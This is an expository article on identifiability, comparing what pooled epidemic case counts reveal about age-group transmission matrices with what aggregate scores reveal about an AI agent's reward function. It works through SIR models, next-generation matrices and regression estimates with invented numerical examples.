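# What aggregate data can identify: age-structured epidemics from pooled case counts, and AI objectives from evaluation scores

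## Identifiability, epidemic models with age groups, and the inference of rewards

An unknown quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if perfect, unlimited data of that kind would determine its value. An epidemiologist may want to use daily case counts to infer the rates at which age groups infect one another. A safety researcher may want to use a record of an AI system's choices to infer the objective behind them. Often both have only aggregate data, because health agencies publish cases summed over all ages and AI developers publish benchmark scores averaged over many test items. Before choosing a statistical method, it helps to know whether such data could determine the unknown quantity even in principle.

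*A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) distinguishes statistical inference, which is about how to learn from data, from identification analysis, which is about what there is to learn. It traces the distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined "identifiability" in 1949 and wanted to separate the problems caused by small samples from the limits that remain with infinitely many observations. Researchers in econometrics, biological modelling and causal inference then developed their own definitions. Epidemic modelling and the inference of AI objectives share this mathematics, but there is no established joint literature on the two.

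### When data fix a quantity

Basse and Bojinov's general definition of identifiability uses a set of candidate worlds and two rules. One rule gives the data an observer would receive in each world, and the other gives the quantity of interest. The quantity is identifiable if any two worlds with the same data also have the same value of the quantity. When the unknown is a model's full list of parameters, this is the textbook condition that the map from parameters to data is one-to-one.

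If an observer knows only that a + b = 10, then a = 3, b = 7 fits, and so does a = 4, b = 6. Observing the same total every day for a year would not help tell them apart. Parameter values that would produce exactly the same data form an indistinguishable set, which here is the line a + b = 10. The sum itself is identifiable. If neither term can be negative, a must lie between 0 and 10. This is partial identification, in which the data narrow a quantity to a range without fixing it. The same problem occurs in models of change over time. *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (Alsammani, 2026) gives the equation dx/dt = −pqx, where a perfect record of x determines only the product pq.

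Sometimes the data leave only a few possible answers rather than a whole line of them. Suppose the observer also learns that ab = 21. The two numbers must then be 3 and 7, but either could be a. Alsammani gives the example of a drug that moves between the blood and a tissue. If researchers measure only the concentration in the tissue, swapping the rate at which the drug leaves the body with the rate at which it returns to the blood doesn't change the measurements. Knowing which rate is larger would resolve the ambiguity. So would measuring the concentration in the blood instead, because the same equations then give every rate a unique value. Whether a model is identifiable therefore depends on what the observer measures.

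The discussion so far concerns structural identifiability, which sets aside noise and sample size. Practical identifiability concerns whether finite, noisy data can narrow a parameter to a useful range. Chowell, Dahal and colleagues (2023), in *Structural identifiability analysis of epidemic models based on differential equations*, point out that a parameter that is not structurally identifiable cannot be practically identifiable. However, a structurally identifiable parameter can still be practically unidentifiable. Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, propose a simple measure of a parameter's uncertainty, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the upper to the lower bound of its confidence interval. A value of 1 means that the upper bound is ten times the lower. In their simulations, this index generally fell as the data series grew longer,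 and tended to rise with noise and with the number of parameters estimated together. They also warn that a narrow interval can still miss the true value.

### The SIR model

The standard starting point in epidemic modelling is the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into the susceptible (S), the infectious (I) and the recovered (R). People move from one compartment to the next:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

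dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The recovery rate γ sets the mean infectious period, 1/γ. The basic reproduction number R0, the mean number of infections that one case causes when everyone is susceptible, is therefore β/γ. The incidence, or number of new infections per day, is βSI/N, and case counts are a record of it.

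An observer of incidence never sees S or I directly, yet can do without them. Write y for incidence, b for β/N, and u for the proportional growth rate of incidence, (dy/dt)/y. The equations above give u = b(S − I) − γ and du/dt = bγI − 2by. Solving these for S and I and putting the results back into y = bSI leaves

bγ²y = w² + γ(u + γ)w, where w = du/dt + 2by.

Only b and γ are unknown in this equation. Everything else can be read off the case curve, and each day of the epidemic gives another equation in the same two unknowns. Alsammani analyzed the SIR model with software that automates such eliminations, and it classified both the transmission rate and the recovery rate as identifiable from incidence. R0 can then be calculated if the initial number of susceptible people is known.

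The case curve fixes b, which is the ratio β/N, so the observer needs the population size N from another source to get β. Liyanage, Saucedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl*, found this in a close relative of the SIR model that adds a latent stage between infection and infectiousness. Incidence could separate β from N only when the initial conditions, which add up to N, were known. For most countries a census provides N, though the size of the population at risk may be less clear.

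In practice, the parameters are much harder to identify, especially early in an outbreak. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow roughly exponentially at the rate β − γ, and one growth rate cannot determine two parameters. *Post-death Transmission of Ebola* (2014) gives an example in which infections grow at a rate of 1/28 per day. In the SIR model, R0 equals one plus the product of the growth rate and the infectious period, so infectious periods of 14, 28 and 42 days give R0 values of 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. The paper reports that all three versions fit the early data equally well, although their long-term courses can differ greatly. Incomplete reporting adds another unknown that the early data cannot determine. If health authorities record a constant fraction of infections, recorded cases grow at β − γ whatever that fraction is. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered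 model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) shows that the fraction and β can be estimated only once the outbreak has left its exponential phase.

This is consistent with the structural result. The three Ebola curves differ from the first day, because susceptible people start to run out at once, but at first the differences are far too small to see through the noise. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, measured how much information SIR data give about various quantities as an outbreak unfolds. R0 and the final size (the share of people infected by the end) were often poorly identified. The height of the peak, its timing and the initial growth rate were better identified: by the time the outbreak peaked, the data had made their true values more than 20 times as probable, on average, as they were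 beforehand. *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models* (2021) reports that practical identifiability breaks down in much the same way across several model formulations, including some whose parameters are structurally identifiable.

### Age groups and the next-generation matrix

Children and adults differ in whom they meet, in susceptibility (how easily they catch the infection) and in infectivity (how much they pass on). The age-structured SIR model gives each group j its own compartments and replaces the single transmission rate with a table of them:

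dSⱼ/dt = −Sⱼ Σₖ βⱼₖIₖ

dIⱼ/dt = Sⱼ Σₖ βⱼₖIₖ − γIⱼ

Here βⱼₖ is the rate at which one infectious person in group k infects a given susceptible person in group j, and the sum runs over all groups k. Row j of the matrix corresponds to the group being infected, and column k to the group infecting it.

With n groups there are n² rates. Modellers rarely try to estimate all of them from cases, and rely on surveys of social contacts instead. Suer, Ponge and colleagues (2026), in *A comparison of contact patterns derived from the population structure*, use a German survey in which 7,481 participants reported 23,146 individual contacts, sorted into 17 age groups. The resulting table has 289 entries. Contacts are mutual, so the total number that children have with adults must equal the total that adults have with children. Where this symmetry holds, 153 entries are free. Contact surveys do not measure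 how easily infection passes at each contact, so modellers often have to assume it. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* allows three clinical classes of infectious people to differ in transmissibility per contact, but sets the three values equal in its simulations because aggregate surveillance data could not separate them.

To get from rates to numbers of infections, epidemiologists use the next-generation matrix, K. Its entry Kⱼₖ, in row j and column k, is the mean number of infections in group j caused by one case in group k when everyone is susceptible. In the model above that is βⱼₖNⱼ/γ, since the case meets Nⱼ susceptible people in group j and stays infectious for 1/γ days on average. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, use the same order of indices. (Contact surveys tend to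 put the person who answers in the row, so anyone who builds K from a survey has to watch which way round the table goes.)

Here is an invented example for a population that is 30 per cent children:

| | caused by one child case | caused by one adult case |
|---|---|---|
| infections in children | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| infections in adults | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Ten infected children cause, on average, 12 infections in children and 7 in adults, 19 altogether. Those 19 cause 30.5, and the generation after that has 46.75. The growth factor per generation falls from 1.9 to 1.61 to 1.53 and approaches 1.5 as the mix of cases approaches half children and half adults. This limit is R0, which in general is the largest eigenvalue of K. For two groups, Diekmann and colleagues give R0 = (T + √(T² − 4D))/2, where T is the sum of the two diagonal entries of K and D is its determinant. In the example, T = 2 and D = 0.96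 − 0.21 = 0.75, so R0 = 1.5.

R0 measures growth per generation of infection, not per day, so a high R0 does not by itself mean a fast epidemic. Diekmann and colleagues prove that R0 exceeds 1 exactly when the early growth rate is positive.

### Markov decision processes, policies and rewards

The usual model of an agent that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of environment states and a set of actions the agent can take. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A reward function assigns a number to each such step, and a discount rate between 0 and 1 makes later reward count for less. The agent's policy is its probability of taking each action in each state.

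An optimal policy always picks an action with the highest value, meaning the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. People make mistakes, and many models of behaviour allow for this. A Boltzmann-rational policy takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(c × value), where the positive constant c sets how sharply the agent favours better actions. Suppose a robot faces two corridors worth 1 and 0. With c = 1 it takes the better one 73 per cent of the time, and with c = 3, 95 per cent. Corridors worth 6 and 5 would give the same percentages, since only the difference in value matters. Two reward functions can therefore produce the same policy even in a single choice. With many steps there are more ways for this to happen, and the best known is potential shaping, which adds reward and takes it back as the agent moves between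 states.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an unknown reward function from the observed policy it produces. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with revealed preference in economics and mention the study of animal behaviour among its uses. They also distinguish two purposes that call for different standards. An engineer who wants a machine to copy a skilled driver can accept a wrong account of the driver's motives if the machine copies well, but a researcher who wants to understand those motives needs the account to be right.

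Treating the whole policy as observed is an idealisation, like assuming a noise-free case curve. A real observer sees a finite run of actions and may never see what the agent would do in a rare state. IRL also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how rewards lead to actions, just as inference from case counts needs something like the SIR equations. Identifiability results hold only if that assumption is right. Skalse and Abate doubt it will ever be entirely right for people, and show that even a small error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities can badly distort the inferred reward function.

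### Summaries inherit every ambiguity

Both problems have the same form. A parameter produces full behaviour, and a summary function turns that behaviour into the data an observer receives.

| | Epidemic with age groups | Agent with a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | transmission rates between groups | reward function |
| Full behaviour | infections in every group over time | policy |
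| Summary | pooled case counts | aggregate score |

Let f be the map from parameters to full behaviour and h the summary function, so that an observer of the summary receives h(f(θ)) when the parameter is θ. The result that matters most for what follows takes two lines to prove:

Suppose that θ₁ and θ₂ produce the same full behaviour, so f(θ₁) = f(θ₂).

Then h(f(θ₁)) = h(f(θ₂)), because h acts on the same input both times.

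Parameters that produce the same full behaviour therefore remain indistinguishable in anything computed from it. This is Proposition 2.3 of *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) and Lemma 4 of Skalse and Abate. Both papers state it for reward functions, but the proof does not depend on what θ is. A summary can also make parameters indistinguishable even when their full behaviour differs.

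Different matrices can have the same R0. Suppose we swap the diagonal entries of the matrix in the example above, so that a child infects 0.8 children and 0.7 adults, and an adult infects 0.3 children and 1.2 adults. T and D do not change, so R0 is still 1.5. But in the original matrix a child causes 1.9 infections and an adult 1.1, while in the altered one each causes 1.5. Someone deciding whether to close schools would want to know which matrix is the true one, but couldn't learn this from R0.

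Some summaries do not merge different parameter values. For example, incidence in the one-group SIR model leaves out the separate histories of S and I but still determines β/N and γ. When a summary does merge values, Skalse and colleagues point out that the ambiguity does not matter to a user if all the indistinguishable values give the same answer to that user's question. A health official who asks only whether an outbreak will take off in a fully susceptible population needs only R0, not the rest of the matrix.

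The proof covers only what an observer can compute from the full behaviour. A blood survey that shows who has been infected, or a test of the agent in an environment with different transitions, provides new data and may well distinguish between explanations that fit the old data equally well. If a complete policy leaves some feature of the reward function undetermined, no score computed from that policy can determine it. But when the complete behaviour does determine the answer to a question, a particular summary of it may not, and this has to be worked out for each summary.

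## What the total case curve reveals about transmission between age groups

An official deciding whether to close schools needs to know how much transmission comes from children. Whether the official can learn this from pooled case counts depends on how much information about the next-generation matrix K remains after cases are summed over ages, first while nearly everyone is susceptible and then as susceptible people run out. We assume for now that health authorities record every infection and that nobody is immune at the start, since unknown reporting rates and prior immunity would only add ambiguity.

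### Early growth with only the total observed

Count time in generations of infection, and let x(t) list the infections in each group in generation t. While almost everyone is susceptible,

x(t+1) = K x(t),

and the observer receives only y(t), the sum of the entries of x(t).

Take any invertible matrix M whose columns each sum to 1. Multiplying x(t) by M moves infections between groups but keeps their total, and so does multiplying by the inverse, M⁻¹. Now construct a second epidemic with

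K′ = M⁻¹KM and x′(0) = M⁻¹x(0).

Its next generation is x′(1) = M⁻¹KMM⁻¹x(0) = M⁻¹Kx(0) = M⁻¹x(1). Repeating the step gives x′(t) = M⁻¹x(t) in every generation, so the two epidemics have the same total throughout this early phase. Some choices of M are ruled out because they make an entry of K′ or x′(0) negative. But if all entries of K and x(0) are positive, every small enough change of this kind gives another possible epidemic. Chowell and colleagues list this type of argument, the similarity transformation approach, among the standard methods of identifiability analysis.

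With n groups, there are n² + n unknowns, which are the entries of K and the initial infections, or seeds, in x(0). M has n² entries and must meet n conditions on its column sums, so the unknowns can move in n² − n directions without changing the total. The observer can therefore recover at most 2n numbers. If the observer knows the seeds, M must also leave x(0) unchanged. This adds only n − 1 conditions, because M already preserves the total, and leaves (n − 1)² directions free. For the 17 age groups of the German contact survey, K has 289 entries and 256 directions are free, so a perfect record of early totals would determine at most 33 numbers.

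The recoverable numbers have a concrete form. For two groups the totals obey the rule

y(t+2) = T y(t+1) − D y(t),

where T is again the sum of the diagonal entries of K and D its determinant. The first two totals, together with T and D, determine every later total. Four generations are usually enough to work out all four numbers, and a fifth adds nothing. R0 depends only on T and D, so it survives pooling. With more groups the rule has more terms, but as long as all the entries of K are positive the ratio of successive totals still approaches R0.

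Sometimes the observer can recover even less. In the previous section's altered matrix, every case causes 1.5 others, whatever the patient's age, so the totals grow by half in each generation, as they would in a population without age groups.

Real data count cases by day rather than by generation of infection. Pooling preserves the daily growth rate, but converting that rate to R0 requires the generation time, as the Ebola example showed.

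Work on linear models in biology uses the same kind of counting. *Identifiability results for several classes of linear compartment models* (2014) gives an example with seven parameters where the data determine only five combinations of them, so infinitely many parameter values fit. *Identifiable reparametrizations of linear compartment models* (2013) studies models in which material leaks out of every compartment, and finds that none with more than one compartment is identifiable.

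### Three matrices with the same totals

Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 infected children and 10 infected adults, and that the observer knows this. Here are three invented matrices that produce the same totals:

| | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| child infections caused by one child case | 1.6 | 1.675 | 0.4 |
| adult infections caused by one child case | 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.4 |
| child infections caused by one adult case | 0.4 | 0.825 | 0.6 |
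| adult infections caused by one adult case | 0.4 | 0.325 | 1.6 |
| total cases in the first four generations | 20, 30, 52, 92 | 20, 30, 52, 92 | 20, 30, 52, 92 |
| R0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| reproduction number if transmission from children is halved | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.68 |
| reproduction number if transmission from adults is halved | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.00 |

All three matrices have trace T = 2 and determinant D = 0.4, so they all give the same next total, 2 × 92 − 0.4 × 52 = 163.2. K₃ is K₁ with the labels "child" and "adult" exchanged. K₂ is K₁ transformed by the matrix M, which has 0.75 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere.

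An official who thought the true matrix was K₁ or K₂ would halve transmission from children and expect the outbreak to stop growing. If K₃ were true, each case would still cause 1.68 others after this measure, and the official should have acted on adults instead. More days of total case counts would not show which matrix is correct. Splitting the first new generation by age would, since K₁, K₂ and K₃ predict 20, 25 and 10 child cases, respectively, out of 30.

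The first two totals require the four entries of K to add up to 3, and any K that fits must also have T = 2 and D = 0.4. If the top left entry is a, the other diagonal entry is 2 − a, and the two off-diagonal entries add up to 1 and have the product a(2 − a) − 0.4. Two non-negative numbers that add up to 1 have a product between 0 and 0.25, so a must lie either between 0.23 and 0.41 or between 1.59 and 1.77. Halving transmission from children would bring the reproduction number to between 1.68 and 1.77 if a is in the lower range, and to between 0.89 and 1.01 if it is in the upper range. The totals therefore narrow a to two ranges, but they don't determine whether halving transmission from children would leave the reproduction number well above 1 or bring it to about 1 or below.

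The gap between the ranges also causes trouble for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a common method for exploring the parameter values that fit some data. It moves through those values in random steps. Wang and Han (2026), in *A Replica Exchange Markov Chain Monte Carlo Method for Disconnected Implicit Manifolds*, point out that when the fitting values fall into separate pieces, methods that move along them in small steps can never cross from one piece to another. Such a method could start at K₁ and find K₂ but would never reach K₃, so the analyst would report with confidence that closing schools works. Wang and Han address this by running a second chain that can leave the fitting values and letting the two chains exchange positions.

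### When susceptible people run out

Once a substantial share of the population has been infected, new infections in each group shrink with the share of that group still susceptible:

xⱼ(t+1) = sⱼ(t) Σₖ Kⱼₖxₖ(t),

where sⱼ(t) is the share of group j still susceptible. The argument with M now generally fails. M mixes the groups, whereas depletion acts on each group separately, and the two operations give different results depending on their order.

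The final size shows how much information this can add. In the SIR model, the final share zⱼ infected in group j satisfies

−ln(1 − zⱼ) = Σₖ KⱼₖNₖzₖ/Nⱼ,

where Nⱼ is the size of group j. In a large population that is 30 per cent children, K₁ leads to 41 per cent of everyone being infected, K₂ to 28 per cent and K₃ to 72 per cent. Three epidemics that were identical in their early totals end up far apart.

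If there were equal numbers of children and adults, however, the figures would be 61, 46 and 61 per cent. K₁ and K₃ would then produce identical total case curves, because swapping the labels of two groups of equal size with equal seeds does not change the total. Depletion rules out the continuous range of alternatives near K₁, but not K₃, which is K₁ with the two groups swapped.

A worse case arises naturally when everyone is equally susceptible and mixes at random, but children and adults differ in infectivity. Every case then infects children and adults in the ratio 3 to 7. Suppose a child causes 3.2 infections and an adult 1.2, or alternatively a child causes 0.4 and an adult 2.4. The average is 1.8 either way, since 0.3 × 3.2 + 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 2.4. If the initial cases are also in the ratio 3 to 7, both versions have the same totals throughout the epidemic. Yet halving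 transmission from children would cut R0 to 1.32 in the first version and only to 1.74 in the second. *Modeling complex systems* (2021) states the general result that, when contacts are homogeneous, differences in infectiousness alone have no effect on the epidemic's course. Differences in susceptibility do, because the most susceptible people catch the infection first, and the final size is then smaller than a homogeneous model predicts.

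The shape of the later curve can suggest how groups transmit to each other, but it can't establish it. *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks* (2023) simulates two epidemics whose total incidence has two peaks. In one, two weakly connected groups have their outbreaks at different times, so each peak belongs to one group. In the other, the two groups mix at random and differ only in the length of the latent stage. Other explanations are also possible, according to the paper. An epidemiologist who sees two peaks would therefore need evidence from outside the curve to conclude that they came from two weakly connected groups.

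### What symbolic analysis finds

For larger models, symbolic software can eliminate the unobserved variables and check which parameters the remaining equation determines, as the previous section did by hand for the SIR model. The results closest to the age-group problem are for models with several kinds of infectious people.

Liyanage and colleagues analyzed a model in which symptomatic and asymptomatic people transmit at different rates and the observer sees only new symptomatic cases. All the parameters were identifiable when the initial conditions were known, but without them neither the two transmission rates nor the fraction of infections that cause symptoms could be identified. In this model new infections always split between the two classes in the same proportion, and both classes recover at the same rate. Any mismatch between that proportion and the initial mix of infectious people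 therefore dies away at the recovery rate. After a few infectious periods, the curve depends only on a weighted average of the two transmission rates, so the observer has to separate them using the first days of the epidemic, when there are fewest cases. If the initial mix already matches the proportion, the rates can't be separated even then, as in the example with a ratio of 3 to 7.

Software results don't rule out such exceptions, because they hold for almost all parameter values and starting states, not every one. Alsammani warns that the answer at a particular starting state can differ from the general one in either direction.

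Additional data can make more parameters identifiable. In a model that includes deaths from the disease, Liyanage and colleagues found that new cases alone identified only the rate at which latent infections become infectious, unless the initial conditions were known. Adding a record of deaths made every parameter identifiable even when the initial conditions were unknown. Their Ebola model, which has separate transmission rates for people in the community, in hospital and after death, was too large for the software to analyze from new cases alone until they reduced it by hand. A model with seventeen age groups would have many more equations and hundreds of transmission rates.

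*Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) examined 255 versions of published model structures for these problems. The versions differed in what was observed and in which parameters could change over time. The transmission rate was identifiable in 59 of 98 SIR versions and 101 of 157 versions with a latent stage.

A fitting routine can settle on the wrong parameters even when only two sets fit the data. In *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026) studied the SIR model with a latent stage when the observer sees the number of people currently infectious. Swapping the rate of leaving the latent stage with the recovery rate gives exactly the same data if the initial conditions are changed to match. They generated data with rates of 0.3 and 0.1,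 then tried to recover those rates from a million starting guesses, about 80 per cent of which led to the wrong pair. R0 is 2 for the true pair and 0.67 for the wrong one. The effective reproduction number, which accounts for people who are no longer susceptible, is 1.4 at the start for both, and Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen prove that the data always determine it. In this example, the wrong pair requires an initial susceptible population 2.1 times the whole population, so an analyst who imposed the known population size could have rejected it.

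*Structural identifiability analysis of PDEs* (Renardy, Kirschner and Eisenberg, 2021) extends the elimination method to models that treat age as continuous, so the number of infected people is a function of both age and time. Such models need a separate condition at age zero, which describes newborns and can provide additional information. The analysis assumes that the observer sees the output at every age and time, so showing that a parameter is identifiable in this setting would not show that pooled counts can identify it. A parameter that is not identifiable even with these observations cannot be identified from pooled counts either, because the total is computed from them.

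### Why the information may arrive too late

Even if depletion makes some feature of K structurally identifiable, the observer has to wait until its effect stands out from the noise, as with the three Ebola curves. No study cited here measures how long this takes for a matrix of age groups, but *Fractional Order or False Memory* (Hossain and Alam, 2026) measures it for a single extra parameter in a one-group model.

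Their extra parameter, the order, lies between 0 and 1 and makes the epidemic depend on its own past. When the order is 1, the model is the ordinary SIR model. With constant transmission and perfect data, the order is structurally identifiable from the very beginning of the curve. But they prove that parameter sets with the same growth rate and initial amplitude are almost impossible to tell apart during exponential growth, however long it lasts, because the total information that separates them stays below a fixed limit. For orders of 0.9 and 1, for example, any test based on such data has error rates that add up to at least 0.83, compared with 1 for guessing.

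In Hossain and Alam's simulations, an epidemic starts with 10 initial infections in a population of a million, and cases peak on day 95. A standard test rejected each wrong order in at most 5 per cent of runs after 60 or 80 days, but in 95 to 100 per cent after 100 days. In one run, three versions of the model fitted the first 60 days about equally well but predicted peaks of 38,147, 25,517 and 21,806 cases a day, when the true peak was 29,070. These results assume that counts vary no more than they would by chance. Reported cases usually vary more, and when they allowed for this, the test rejected each wrong order in at most 2 per cent of runs even after 100 days.

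A decision about schools is most useful well before the peak. If one extra parameter is this hard to recover before then, the n² entries of K are unlikely to be easier. Waiting until the epidemic ends isn't always enough. *On parameter identifiability in network-based epidemic models* (2022) tried to recover the infection rate and the average number of contacts from the early growth rate and the final size. In its network model, these two measurements determine both parameters, but quite different pairs of parameter values give nearly the same measurements, so a small error in either measurement can produce a large error in the estimates.

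### Transmission that changes over time

Everything so far assumes that transmission rates stay constant, but in most real epidemics they change as people become cautious, governments close workplaces, and schools reopen. If the model allows the transmission rate to take any value each day, the information gained from depletion disappears.

Hossain and Alam prove this for one group. In their argument for the ordinary SIR case, we choose any daily recovery rate γ between 0 and 1 and any initial number of infectious people. Each day, we subtract the reported cases from S, add them to I, and remove a fraction γ of I. We then set that day's transmission rate to the number of new cases multiplied by N/(SI). As long as the cases never use up the susceptible population, the model reproduces the data exactly for any initial choices, so a perfect fit is no evidence for the chosen recovery rate.

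The same method works with age groups. We can multiply any K with positive entries, in each generation, by the factor that matches the observed total. As long as no group runs out of susceptible people, every pattern of who infects whom then fits the totals exactly, including patterns that constant transmission would have ruled out.

Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19*, construct two epidemics with identical daily confirmed cases but quite different effective reproduction numbers. Their model separates infectious people who have been confirmed by a test from those who are undetected. Both epidemics begin in a population of 20 million with 800 undetected and 100 confirmed infectious people. In the first, 30 per cent of infectious people recover or die each day, and tests find 20 per cent of the undetected ones who remain. In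 the second, the figures are 5 per cent and about 14.7 per cent. Zhou and Ji make the confirmed cases match by choosing a different series of daily transmission rates for each epidemic.

On the first day, both epidemics have 112 confirmed cases, because 0.2 × 0.7 × 800 and 0.147 × 0.95 × 800 are both about 112. Suppose the next day's count is also 112. The number of undetected infectious people must then stay at 800. The first epidemic loses 352 of them in a day through recovery, death and detection, so it needs 352 new infections. The second loses 152 and needs as many new infections. Dividing by the 900 infectious people gives daily transmission rates of 0.39 and 0.17. People stay infectious for an average of 3.3 days in the first epidemic and 20 days in the second, so the effective reproduction numbers are 1.30 and 3.38. The second epidemic has less transmission per day but a higher reproduction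 number, and confirmed cases alone do not distinguish the two.

The number of undetected infections makes Zhou and Ji's problem harder, but there are other sources of ambiguity. *Assessing epidemic curves for evidence of superspreading* (2021) describes a similar trade-off, in which changing the distribution of times between one infection and the next leaves the expected cases the same if daily transmission is adjusted to match. The paper therefore takes the distribution from earlier studies and holds it fixed.

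Modellers can make transmission partly identifiable by restricting how it may change, for instance by requiring it to vary smoothly or to depend on people's behaviour, but their estimates then depend partly on the restriction. *Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* (2026) fitted models of this kind to several waves in New York City. The fits still could not fully separate the underlying transmission rate from the strength of people's reaction, and the estimates did not establish that transmission was higher in the third wave than in the first two.

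Zhou and Ji tested how much their estimates depended on prior assumptions, using simulated data with a true mean infectious period of 9.3 days. Widening the prior on the infectious period had little effect on the estimated reproduction number when the prior was centred near the true value, but centring it on 20 days moved the estimates well away from the truth. They suggest that different prior assumptions may partly explain why the reproduction numbers reported for COVID-19 varied so much between studies.

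## What counts split by age add, and what they still leave open

Counts split by age show which groups caught the infection, but not which groups passed it on. How much the official deciding about schools can learn from them depends on how detailed they are. The observer may have only each group's total infections at the end of the outbreak, or may be able to follow each group's cases throughout. We assume at first that health authorities record every infection.

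### Final sizes by age

With n age groups there are n final sizes, but K has n² entries. Britton therefore says in the lecture *L8, Estimation uncertainty + Herd immunity* (2022) that it is impossible to estimate K from final sizes alone.

Suppose an outbreak in a population of 300 children and 700 adults, all susceptible at the start, infects 210 people in each group. That is 70 per cent of the children and 30 per cent of the adults. The final-size equation from the previous section then fixes only two sums: one child case and one adult case must together cause 1.72 infections in children and 1.19 in adults. Here are two invented matrices that satisfy this:

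| | children transmit more | adults transmit more |
|---|---|---|
| child infections caused by one child case | 1.40 | 0.32 |
| adult infections caused by one child case | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| child infections caused by one adult case | 0.32 | 1.40 |
| adult infections caused by one adult case | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| R0 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| reproduction number if transmission from children is halved | 0.93 | 1.11 |

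Halving transmission from children would have prevented a large outbreak under one matrix but not under the other. Final sizes also do not determine R0 here, although the early growth of the pooled counts would.

Susceptibility is easier to recover than infectivity. Britton (1998), in *Estimation in multitype epidemics*, assumes proportionate mixing, which means that the people someone meets do not depend on that person's own group. We can then treat everyone as facing the same total exposure E over the outbreak, and the final-size equation becomes

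−ln(1 − zⱼ) = E × (susceptibility of group j).

If mixing were proportionate in the example, children would be about 3.4 times as susceptible as adults (1.20/0.36). The infectivities affect the final sizes only through E, which is a single number, so we cannot tell from the final sizes how much of the exposure came from each group.

Britton compared three kinds of data from large outbreaks: a complete record of the epidemic, a continuous record of removals (the times at which people stop being infectious), and the final state only. All three allow good estimates of the susceptibilities, with errors that halve when the population is four times as large. In most cases, the complete record and the record of removals allow equally good estimates of the infectivities, but the infectivities cannot be identified from the final state alone.

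When some groups are equally susceptible, removals no longer give reliable estimates of those groups' infectivities, however large the population. A complete record can still give reliable estimates in principle, but the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the population size. Halving the error could require increasing the population from a thousand to a trillion.

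The earlier example, where children and adults differed only in infectivity, shows why. Each day both groups lose the same fraction of their susceptible members, so new cases stay in the ratio 3 to 7. Someone who knew the total could work out both age curves from it, so splitting the counts by age would add nothing.

### Estimating the matrix by regression

When the mix of cases does change, daily counts by age can identify the whole matrix. Yaari, Dattner and Huppert (2017), in *A two-stage approach for estimating the parameters of an age-group epidemic model*, show this by turning the problem into a linear regression. In their model, the new infections in group j on day t are

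iⱼ(t) = sⱼ(t−1) Σₖ Kⱼₖ Lₖ(t).

Here sⱼ is the share of group j still susceptible. Lₖ(t) counts recent infections in group k, each weighted by how infectious a person is that many days after infection. The model takes this infectiousness profile as known. (One sentence in the paper defines the indices of K the other way round, but its equations use the order given here.)

An observer who knows the initial susceptible shares can calculate everything in this equation except K. Each day therefore gives one linear equation for each row of K. For the children's row, write a for the number of child infections caused by one child case and b for the number caused by one adult case. Each day's equation has the form

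new child infections = a × X₁(t) + b × X₂(t),

where X₁ and X₂ are the child and adult values of L multiplied by the susceptible share of children. Stacking the days and rows gives a matrix X, and the least-squares estimate of K is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀi, where i lists the observed infections.

This works only if XᵀX has an inverse. For the children's row, that requires

ΣX₁² ΣX₂² − (ΣX₁X₂)² ≠ 0,

with the sums running over days. The left-hand side is zero exactly when X₁ and X₂ are proportional, which happens if the two case curves are. With 3 child cases for every 7 adult cases throughout, every day repeats the same equation, and the data determine only 3a + 7b. The two versions of the earlier example have a = 0.96, b = 0.36 and a = 0.12, b = 0.72. Both give 5.4.

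Early growth also tends to produce proportional curves, because while nearly everyone is susceptible, the mix of cases settles towards fixed proportions, whatever the seeds were. With K₁ from the previous section, children make up 50, 67, 69 and 70 per cent of cases in the first four generations, and the share then barely changes. Without noise, counts for two groups over the first three generations can determine K exactly, but those generations have the fewest cases. Later, the groups may run out of susceptible people at different rates, which changes the mix again and gives the regression new information.

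### How well the regression works

Real counts are noisy, so Yaari and colleagues estimate K in two stages. They first smooth the counts with a seven-day moving average and run the regression. They then use the resulting estimate as the starting point for a maximum-likelihood search, which adjusts K until the model's epidemic best matches the original counts. Searches from random starting points almost always gave worse estimates, because a search can stop at a matrix that fits better than similar ones but isn't the best overall.

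They tested the method on simulated outbreaks among one million children and two million adults, of whom 40 per cent were susceptible at the start. They used three matrices, all with an R0 of 3, and generated 500 noisy data sets for each. The table gives the typical error in one entry of K, calculated from the total squared errors they report. The true entries lie between 0.75 and 2.5.

| infections caused by one child case and one adult case | one outbreak, initial susceptibility known | one outbreak, initial susceptibility unknown | ten outbreaks, known | ten outbreaks, unknown |
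|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 and 2.25 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 2.5 and 3.33 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

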